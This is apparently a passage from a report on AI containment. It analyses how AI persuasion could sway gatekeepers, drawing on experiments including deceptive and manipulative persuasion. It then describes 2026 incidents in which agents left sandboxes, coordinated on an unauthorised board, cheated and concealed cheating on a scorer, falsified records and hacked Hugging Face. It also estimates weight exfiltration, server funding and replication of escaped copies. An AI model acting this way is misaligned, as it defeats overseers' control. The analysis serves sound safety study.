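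The same formula applies when an AI approaches one person many times. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, sent fake phishing emails to more than 19,000 hospital staff over eight months. About 10 per cent clicked in the first month. If everyone had a 10 per cent chance of clicking each month, 57 per cent would have clicked at least once by the end. The actual share was a little over half.

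An organisation can lower the chance that persuasion succeeds by requiring several people to agree, which works like adding layers of containment. If three people each have an independent 1 per cent chance of giving in, the chance that all three do is one in a million. Almost any serious organisation could adopt this rule, but the AI-box games did not include it.

But the three have to fail independently. Suppose that one time in 200 the AI finds an argument that would convince anybody. On those occasions all three give in together, so the chance of release is at least

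$$\frac{1}{200} = 0.005.$$

That is 5,000 times as high as one in a million, even though each person is still quite unlikely to yield. Adding a fourth and fifth person would barely help, because the argument works on them too.

Good arguments are the most likely to persuade all three engineers. Emotional pressure that works on a lonely engineer may not work on a colleague with a busy family, but a calculation that a network connection would speed up a vaccine should persuade all of them if it is correct. They may also share vulnerabilities, such as having a manager who wants results by Friday. It would help to pick people with different jobs and bosses, and to have one of them decide without reading anything the AI wrote.

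An AI that needs to persuade only one person in a hundred has a harder time if people react alike. If everyone responds to an argument in the same way, one that fails with the first person will also fail with the other 99. The AI could get some variety in reactions by writing a different message to each person.

The rule also fails if the AI can pretend to be two of the three. In early 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering company, received an email about a secret transaction and suspected a trick. He then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, but criminals had used AI to fake everyone else on the call. Their apparent agreement, which should have protected the company, overcame his doubts, and he sent about $25 million.

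### Reports, checks and receipts

That summer, an executive at Ferrari detected an impostor who sounded exactly like the chief executive. The impostor rang about a confidential deal, and the executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days before. The caller hung up. However charming or intelligent, the caller could not have known the title without reading the chief executive's messages. Organisations can make checks like this routine, for example by ringing back on a known number before anyone changes a permission.

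People also tell on those who approach them. Suppose that an AI tries one person after another, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of yielding and a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is only

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.05} \approx 17\ \text{per cent}.$$

Those odds are poor for an AI that would lose everything if caught. It could improve them by writing to everyone at once, because people take time to report a message. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that 20 per cent of people reported the fake phishing emails in tests, but that the typical victim clicked within 21 seconds and entered their details less than 30 seconds later.

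A report also has to reach someone who understands it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) describes another lecture, in which Christiano said that an AI could recruit allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was dangerous or the government was abusing its power. Some might resist the shutdown for decent reasons. Lemoine's managers did not face this confusion because he told them openly what he believed.

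Helpers also have to be paid, which leaves a trail. RentAHuman holds a customer's money until the work is done, and it records whether a request came through a software channel or the ordinary website, which the workers can't tell. According to Built In, it pays in cryptocurrency, which can hide a name but usually leaves a public record of the transfer. If a personal agent hired somebody with its user's card, the charge would appear on the user's statement. These records are most useful to an investigator who already suspects something, because a $25 payment to a courier would hardly stand out at a company whose agents make hundreds of such payments a day.

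## Experiments on AI persuasion (2023 to 2026)

Blake Lemoine, the TaskRabbit worker and the defenders of GPT-4o all acted for a machine, but we can't learn from these cases how often an AI could get someone to do that, or whether a human would have been better at it. Controlled experiments come closer to answering these questions. Most are about political opinions, which are easy to ask about and which researchers can shift a little without doing much harm.

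### How to measure a change of mind

In a typical experiment, volunteers rate how far they agree with a statement, such as that the government should build more homes, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each of them at random to one of two groups. One group chats with an AI that has instructions to argue for the statement, while the control group chats with an AI about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the two averages:

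$$\text{effect} = \text{average rating after persuasion} - \text{average rating in the control group}.$$

If the first group ends at 62 and the control group at 52, the effect is 10 percentage points. The control group is needed because people often change their answers the second time they are asked, whatever they have been talking about. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was more open-minded to begin with.

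An average effect of 10 points could mean that everybody moved by 10 points, or that one person in ten swung from one end of the scale to the other while the rest stayed put. The difference would matter a great deal for containment, because an AI that completely wins over one gatekeeper in ten will probably escape, whereas one that nudges every gatekeeper slightly may never get out.

Some researchers also question the same people again weeks or months later, because a change of opinion that doesn't last may have been little more than politeness.

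### Conspiracy theories, debates and a quiz

In 2023, Huang and Wang pooled the existing studies of AI persuasion and found that these early systems were, on average, about as persuasive as people.

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand got a much more striking result with GPT-4, published in *Science* in 2024. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop was just as large two months later. Many people had assumed that argument could not change such believers' minds. A fact-checker judged nearly all of a sample of the AI's claims to be true, so the persuasion was mostly honest. The AI could reply to each person's own reasons, which an advertisement can't do, and it could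 reply to a gatekeeper's reasons in the same way.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, put 900 people into short online debates against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents, human and AI, could also see the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. GPT-4 with these details raised the odds of a person ending up closer to their opponent's view by 81 per cent, compared with human opponents who had no details. So when one of the two was more persuasive than the other, it was GPT-4 in

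$$\frac{1.81}{1 + 1.81} \approx 64\ \text{per cent}$$

of cases. Without the details, GPT-4's lead was small enough to be luck.

In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. On the corrected figures, the gap between GPT-4 with personal details and GPT-4 without them is no longer statistically significant. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with the details beat humans, but it can't show that it won by using them to tailor its arguments.

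Other studies of tailoring have produced conflicting results. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to a reader's psychological profile were more influential than messages it hadn't tailored. Argyle (2025) found that neither tailoring nor conversation added much to a single generic message. In the largest test, also from 2025, tailoring added less than half a point on average. But the AI in these experiments usually had only a few demographic facts or a short statement to work with, far less than an AI would know about a gatekeeper after handling their email for a year.

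In the conspiracy experiment, the AI was mostly telling the truth. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025, often cited as Schoenegger and colleagues) tested both truthful and deceptive persuasion in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They recruited 1,242 people and gave most of them a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, and others had a chat partner, which was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, the partner had secret instructions to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for succeeding.

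Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5 per cent of the time and the human persuaders 59.9 per cent. When the persuader was lying, the figures were 45.7 per cent for Claude and 35.4 per cent for humans. Some of those people would have answered wrongly anyway, since people who took the quiz alone got about 30 per cent of the answers wrong. Claude's lies raised that error rate by roughly 15 points and the humans' lies by about 8.

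Claude's advantage also shrank as the quiz went on. It began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about a point with each question, which would leave it around 4 points ahead by the tenth. The decline came mainly from the questions on which it lied. People who had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice much less afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. A second model, DeepSeek v3, beat the humans only when it was lying. If gatekeepers react to Claude's lies as the quiz takers did, an AI that lies often will lose their trust. It would do better to be honest for months and lie only once, when it matters most. A quiz of ten consecutive questions can't test that strategy.

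### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025) examines what makes AI persuasive. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. Talking with the AI moved people 41 to 52 per cent further than reading a 200-word message from it. This contradicts Argyle's finding and comes from a much larger sample.

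The researchers gave the models eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. The most persuasive was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, which moved people 27 per cent further than just telling the models to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Many of the claims were false. The latest version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78 per cent of the time under the other strategies but only 62 per cent of the time when it was told to pile up facts. In general, the settings that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. But the falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model that tries to produce 25 facts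 in ten minutes runs out of true ones.

The results on size matter most for arguments about superintelligence. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points of persuasion. That is a steady gain on paper but a flattening one in practice, since every step costs ten times as much as the one before. At that rate, a model would need

$$10^{10/1.6} \approx 1.8\ \text{million}$$

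times as much computing power to add 10 points. Among the models that leading companies had refined for release, size made no clear difference at all.

But size is only one way to make a model more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that were presumably about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently. The researchers also built a scoring program that predicted how far each reply would shift someone's opinion. They had a small model write at least a dozen replies at every turn and send the one with the highest score. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of a much larger model. A superintelligence could presumably do the same with far better predictions of people's reactions, so extrapolating from computing power may badly underestimate its persuasiveness. It may also overestimate it, if there is a limit to how far one conversation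 can shift people's opinions.

Newer models from different companies still differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

### Tricks and signatures

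An AI might also persuade people by manipulating them, and Google DeepMind tests its models for this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini tried to sway their views on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One version was instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. A second version had the same goal without those instructions and was told not to deceive anyone. The control group read cards presenting one side of the issue instead of talking to an AI.

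In the policy studies, Gemini used these techniques in 30 per cent of its replies when ordered to manipulate and in 9 per cent without such orders. The extra manipulation usually did not make it more successful. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of mind, but Gemini may have started appealing to guilt when a conversation was already going badly. It did best on investments and worst on supplements, where the cards sometimes worked better.

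So a laboratory can't judge how dangerous a model is by counting how often it uses manipulative tricks. The result also seems at odds with the AI-box games, in which Tuxedage recommended emotional trickery and won with it. But Tuxedage had hours with one person, while the DeepMind conversations could be as short as five exchanges.

Changing someone's opinion does not necessarily get them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, using their own names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI that argued for the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

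The conversations that changed opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Presenting many facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign the petition. Opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already supported it but hadn't yet acted.

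If this carries over to containment, the gatekeeper most at risk may be one who already thinks the rules are excessive. The AI would only need to get somebody who half agrees with it to act promptly, without winning an argument about whether it is safe. An organisation that picks gatekeepers for their ability to rebut arguments might therefore fail to test how easily they can be prompted to act on doubts they already have about the rules.

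### Debate champions and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with unusually persuasive people. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, as well as professional canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 members of the public. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They and the AI then tried to persuade strangers in a text chat, and the strangers weren't told which they were talking to.

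| Persuader | Advantages | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Long experience and a week's notice | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Choice of topics and paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
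| AI held to human speed and length | None | about 9.7 |
| AI | Replies of about 294 words, almost instantly | about 13 to 14 |

The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. None of the 275 individual human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI's average.

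Much of the AI's lead came from writing longer messages faster. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write equally short messages at the same pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. It still made about a dozen checkable claims in each conversation, down from 37.

That is fairly good news for containment, since operators can slow and shorten an AI's messages, as designers of narrow channels for oracles proposed for other reasons. But a slow AI was still as persuasive as a world-class debater. The format also favored the AI, because canvassers normally work face to face, where they can use their voices and see how somebody is reacting, and here they had to type.

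The table also gives a rough idea of how much skill matters. Debaters with years of competitive experience were less than 4 points more persuasive than ordinary people who had done no preparation. You would expect a wider gap if persuasion depended heavily on intelligence and training. Perhaps skill makes little difference in a short chat with a stranger, or perhaps even the best human debaters are far less persuasive than a superintelligence could be. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't test anyone far more capable than those debaters.

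The last study involved money. People talked to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p, a little over three times as much. (The first version of the paper, in June, said nearly three times.)

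The effects largely faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's 12.9-point effect had shrunk to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. People in the donation study received another £1 after about four and a half months, and those who had talked to the AI gave no more than the others.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | What was left |
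|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Two months | All of it |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36 to 42 per cent |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026 | Five to ten months | About 15 per cent |

The conspiracy result may have lasted because GPT-4 addressed each person's own reasons for believing, leaving them fewer reasons to return to the old belief. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found a different lasting effect in its experiment, where AI conversations reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days but failed to increase it.

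A gatekeeper doesn't have to stay persuaded for long, as SoundLogic's AI-box game showed, so the fading of the effect helps only if the release takes time. An organisation could require the gatekeeper to confirm the decision a month later, without talking to the AI in between. On the 2025 figures, more than half of the persuasive effect would have faded by then.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

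All of these experiments paid people to sit through an argument. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion studies this kind of enforced exposure. In ordinary life people can close the window, so *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) splits persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The usual experiment guarantees that people receive the message.

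Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps together. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users kept the normal chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

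Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and had a tiny effect on a broader set of questions. The one conversation with overt argument moved support for the basic income by 21 points.

The chatbot rarely got the chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four users in ten never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. But the lack of openings can't fully explain the result, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many openings changed their minds no more than the rest. A passing remark in a chat about something else also seems much less persuasive than an argument. The covert remarks came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

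Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that secretly tried to steer its customers would risk losing them.

A gatekeeper has to read what the AI writes, whereas these users did not, and the AI's containment is bound to come up. The first step is therefore almost guaranteed, which makes the 21-point conversation the closer comparison. Most people in it could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still shifted their views. However, unlike a gatekeeper, they had no particular reason to distrust it.

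### The case that people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us think. He reasons that if listening to others had regularly harmed our ancestors, they would have stopped listening, so people must have evolved ways to check what they hear. They compare it with what they already believe, weigh the arguments, and consider whether the speaker knows the subject and means them well.

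False beliefs do spread, but Mercier thinks they mostly fit what people already wanted to believe and have few consequences for those who hold them. In 2016, many Americans said they believed that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child-abuse ring. Anyone who really believed that should have done something drastic. One man went there with a rifle, but nearly everyone else did nothing or left the restaurant a one-star review.

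This supports Mercier's view of people in general, but it is less reassuring about containment, because if an AI can approach thousands of people, it may need only one who will act on what it says.

The best evidence for Mercier's argument comes from elections. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in which campaigns had contacted some voters and not others. Their best estimate was that contact had no effect on whom people voted for in American general elections. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck found, across 59 experiments, that the average campaign advertisement moved people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Eight weeks of covert argument about basic income moved people by the same amount. Campaigns spend billions of dollars and employ clever people, so they would probably have found an easy way to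 change votes if there were one.

The 2026 experiments partly weaken this case. People did badly at one of Mercier's checks, judging whether a claim is plausible. In the June experiments, whether listeners thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were false. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Most listeners probably had no way to check 37 claims in 14 minutes.

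Conversation also seems to persuade voters more than advertisements do. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an experiment in which a six-minute chat moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100, far more than a typical video advertisement. Even some of Donald Trump's supporters warmed to Kamala Harris. The better reason to doubt that AI can change votes is therefore that few voters will sit down for such a chat, rather than that leaflets don't change votes.

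But these experiments have barely tested the central claim, that people are hard to fool *against their interests*, or Narayanan and Kapoor's similar prediction. People lose nothing by signing a petition and very little by giving away part of a £1 bonus. The quiz comes closest to a test, because people who believed Claude's lies lost money. They were answering trivia questions on which they had no strong opinion, though, and Mercier would expect people to defer to a confident partner in that situation. They also stopped deferring once they caught Claude lying, much as he would predict.

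### Volunteers and gatekeepers

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, and most were paid. Changing their minds about a housing policy had no consequences for them or anyone else, and nobody asked them to betray a duty. A gatekeeper has promised an employer not to widen the containment without permission, may have been trained for this situation, and could lose a job or cause a disaster by giving in. The AI-box games included a promise to refuse, but they had no control group, and the players knew the AI was imaginary.

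Some of the differences would help an AI. It could offer a gatekeeper real rewards, make threats as in Anthropic's blackmail test, or spend a year becoming a trusted colleague. None of these experiments lasted longer than 12 weeks, and in most the AI had a single conversation with a stranger.

An experiment on gatekeepers would need people who have something to guard. Suppose several banks and hospitals let researchers test their system administrators. The administrators agree that they may be tested sometime in the next year, as many employees already do with fake phishing emails. Each works with an AI assistant every day and has a written rule never to give it a certain password. The password opens nothing, but they don't know that. At some point the assistant starts trying to get it.

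The researchers would count how many people hand over the password and how many report the attempt. They would also need comparison groups in which a skilled human makes the same attempt, or the assistant makes one plain request and then drops the subject. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the AI was persuasive or the staff were careless. Other groups could test safeguards, such as slowing down the assistant's messages or requiring approval from a second person who hasn't read them.

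Such an experiment would have to be large. If *n* people take part and none of them gives in, the highest rate of giving in that is still reasonably consistent with the result (at the usual 95 per cent level) is about

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

With no failures among 300 administrators, the true failure rate could still be 1 per cent, which is too high if an AI can approach a hundred such people. To bring the possible rate down to 0.1 per cent, the researchers would need about 3,000 people and no failures.

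A high rate of giving in would be easier to interpret than a low one. If 10 per cent of administrators gave the password to an AI and 2 per cent gave it to a skilled human, that would be strong evidence that gatekeepers are a weak point, even though the AI was nowhere near superintelligent. A low rate would apply only to the model and staff tested, so researchers would have to repeat the test with each new model to see whether the rate was rising. They would also have to make sure the model was trying to succeed, because an AI with the goal of escaping later would have a good reason to fail deliberately.

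## AI agents outside their test environments, and whether a spreading system could be stopped (2025 to 2026)

Several AI agents got out of their test environments in 2026, mostly through gaps in the computer systems meant to hold them. Some then broke into other organisations' computers. None is reported to have got out by persuading a gatekeeper.

### The incidents

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

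The July incident was much bigger. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models. About 700 agents were involved over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), although people first thought that one or two were responsible.

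That figure comes from an investigation by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published their findings on how the agents behaved and why in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) also wrote a short summary.

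Each agent had its own sandbox and its own hacking problem to solve. On 8 July an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its problem had no legitimate solution and set up an unauthorised message board. More than 50 other agents were posting there within a few hours. They soon found a way to cheat on any problem in the test, but spent days trying to disguise the cheating because they wrongly thought the automatic scorer would disqualify them if it was obvious. Some agents gave up on their own problems and deliberately ended their runs to gather information for the rest.

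About 1,200 agents used the board, and hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They did so most often to learn how the scorer worked, as part of a plan to cheat on a test.

The agents had computers to attack and mostly left people alone, whereas in 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had expected social engineering to be an oracle's fastest way to power. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and a typical example of the worst cases was a misleading description attached to malicious code. More than 7 per cent of the records the investigators read contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, but these all looked like trial runs that a reader would easily notice.

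OpenAI and the investigators agreed beforehand on a narrow scope for the investigation. It covered the records of about 1,300 agents, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has said that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigators didn't examine this later activity. They also didn't examine agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had not released. The investigators attributed roughly 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

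OpenAI also disclosed a separate incident in which some of its agents had used a public wiki as a shared message board, according to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that test environments had accidentally given models from Anthropic and Meta access to real systems.

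On 20 September another OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and started sending questions to an outside chatbot. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, an alarm went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alarm.

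OpenAI said it would not resume training that model, and it paused all training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. Since then, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company has trained its frontier models without live internet access.

Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, sorts incidents like these into four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Roughly, an AI breaks in when it enters someone else's system, as with the Medicare portal, and breaks out when it gets past the limits of its own environment, as in September. The July agents did both. In a full escape, the AI would run on computers its developer doesn't control. In an insider infiltration, it would have gained a secret hold inside the developer's organisation. Sourbut judges that only the first two have happened so far.

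An agent can break out without fully escaping, because it can act in one place while it runs in another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were acting on that company's servers, but the model choosing each step was still running on computers that OpenAI could switch off. Switching them off would have stopped all 700 agents, whatever they had broken into by then.

### Rogue agents or lax security

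Some researchers think "gone rogue", the phrase used in much of the news coverage, is the wrong description of what the agents did. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that they "did exactly what they were trained to do" in sandboxes with extremely lax security. He said they communicated because they had been rewarded for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called the Hugging Face attack an example of negligence. He sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so he was criticising a company he advises.

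Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, also urges companies to be sceptical of the story that AI agents have gone rogue. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that the agents in Anthropic's case had simply done what people told them to do, and that using words like "rogue" is very risky.

The July test supports this side's argument. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack and had switched off safety filters that would normally have hindered them, so it is not very surprising that they hacked something.

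But nobody had asked them to hack Hugging Face. If a company tells its sales staff to hit a target at any cost, and one of them burgles a rival's office for the customer list, the company set the goal and may have been reckless, but it didn't authorise the burglary. Both descriptions of what happened in July can be true in the same way.

The agents that ended their own runs are harder to fit into Misra's account, because each had been told to solve its own problem and gave up the chance to do so. Perhaps training had rewarded cooperation heavily enough to produce this behavior. The investigators could read what the agents wrote while they worked, but the agreed scope excluded how OpenAI had trained them, so the August findings can't confirm this explanation or rule it out.

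The containment argument begins with an AI that has an aim its operators don't share. These agents' aim differed slightly from OpenAI's. OpenAI wanted to find out how well its models could hack, and the agents were trying to get a passing score. Even that aim made other people's passwords and servers useful to them, roughly as Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence would predict. There is no sign that they wanted to be free or to stay switched on.

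The difference between the two readings matters most for deciding what to fix. If the sandboxes were just badly built, competent engineers can build better ones, but if training tends to produce agents that try to get around any restriction, better sandboxes will work only until the agents become more capable.

I don't find the negligence explanation very comforting, though. Misra said no security engineer would ever have let that system run, but one of the world's leading AI companies did. An AI doesn't need to be brilliant to exploit a security gap its operators left open, and people who expect containment to fail have always expected operators to leave some. In *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Center for AI Safety describes the damage as limited but expects robust containment to take years, while the models improve much faster than computer security does.

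### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw the events of July as a warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the agents as "a fanatically devoted collective". He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar faults and greater abilities could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one controller's command.

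He wrote this in September 2026, so he meant the period from about March to September 2027. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The later steps need agreements between companies and then between governments.

Security specialists were mostly unconvinced that AI agents could take over the internet. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the company iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it runs on many separate networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" means in practice. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea far-fetched and complained that you can invent any number of science-fiction plots if you don't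 have to show how one step leads to the next.

The internet was once much easier to overrun. In November 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and reached perhaps 6,000 of the 60,000 or so computers then connected. It worked on only two kinds of machine, but those were very common. Today the internet connects about 75,000 separately run networks, with phones, cameras, servers and factory equipment from thousands of makers. An attacker would need to exploit many different weaknesses to get into most of them. A superintelligence would still have to find those weaknesses, though it might do so faster than people could repair them.

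Dhamani's question about meaning matters because Amodei made two independent claims, one about control of the entire internet and one about the cost. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of America's largest companies from CrowdStrike's faulty update at about $5.4 billion. Damage of $200 billion would be about 37 times that, but an attacker could cause it without controlling anywhere near the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage, and would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers.

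The remaining objection is that an AI swarm needs more money and computing than an ordinary botnet, which costs its owner very little because the program on each hijacked device is tiny. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that a swarm also has to run AI models, a constraint he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company selling access to a commercial model can notice the swarm and cut it off, while using a model that anyone can download means somebody has to pay for the computers.

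A rough calculation shows why the swarm couldn't simply live on hijacked laptops. Take a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. It fills 1,000 gigabytes of memory, and a typical laptop has 16, so you would need

$$\frac{1000}{16} \approx 63$$

laptops just to hold one copy, and it would run painfully slowly as they passed numbers back and forth over home internet connections. Smaller models fit on smaller machines but are worse at hacking. The more likely arrangement is a few powerful servers that run the model and send orders to a large number of hijacked devices. Investigators who found those servers could then disable the swarm, much as police have disabled ordinary botnets by seizing the computers that control them.

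### Who could unplug it

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technologies, told the Associated Press that an AI bending the rules to reach its goal might find a way to run on an outside company's computers, where its maker couldn't shut it down. The AI would either pay for the service itself or run without the paying customer's knowledge. It could then hack more hardware or acquire money such as bitcoin.

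This would be a full escape in Sourbut's terms. The AI would first have to copy its weights to the new computers, which takes time. Over a connection that carries one gigabit a second, the same 1,000 gigabytes would need

$$\frac{1000 \times 8}{1} = 8000\ \text{seconds} \approx 2.2\ \text{hours}.$$

That is close to the two and a half hours OpenAI took to end the run in September. The September agent was exchanging questions and answers with a chatbot, though, and nothing suggests that it tried to move its weights or had access to them. A developer can also limit the rate of outgoing data so that copying the weights would take months. An AI could instead use a downloadable model made by someone else, but it would then be relying on a different and probably weaker AI to carry out its plans.

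Paying for servers may be the easier part. If each copy of an AI needs a server that rents for $20 an hour, running a thousand copies would cost about $175 million a year. The research company Chainalysis estimated that ransomware victims paid about $814 million in 2024. An AI that stole that much could pay for its thousand servers more than four times over.

Theft of computing is also fairly common. In 2018 an outside security company discovered that hackers were mining cryptocurrency on Tesla's cloud account without Tesla noticing. A large AI model would be harder to hide because it uses expensive chips that people watch more closely, and someone would usually see the bill eventually.

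Aguirre and Lee disagree less than they seem to. Aguirre is right that the AI's maker would lose the power to stop it. But somebody would still own each computer, and that person could pull the plug on being told what was running there. What matters is how long each copy lasts before its host finds out. If a copy starts *b* new copies a day and survives for *L* days on average, then each one leaves behind

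$$R = b \times L$$

others. Say that each copy manages to start a new one every ten days. If hosts take 15 days to find a copy, *R* is 1.5, and 100 copies become almost 5,800 after ten rounds. If hosts take five days, *R* is 0.5 and the copies die out. Defenders therefore don't have to catch every copy at once, and cloud companies that warned each other quickly could make the difference.

Epidemiologists use the same calculation for diseases, but an AI could change its behaviour when it saw copies disappearing. It might stop spreading for a year and leave spare copies on disks that nobody checks. Even a simple program can be very hard to eradicate. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from late 2008, and although a group of companies largely cut it off from its makers within months, hundreds of thousands of computers still carried it years later. Those remaining copies did little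 because nobody was sending them orders, but a remaining copy of an AI could make its own plans if its machine could run it.

### The 35-second halt

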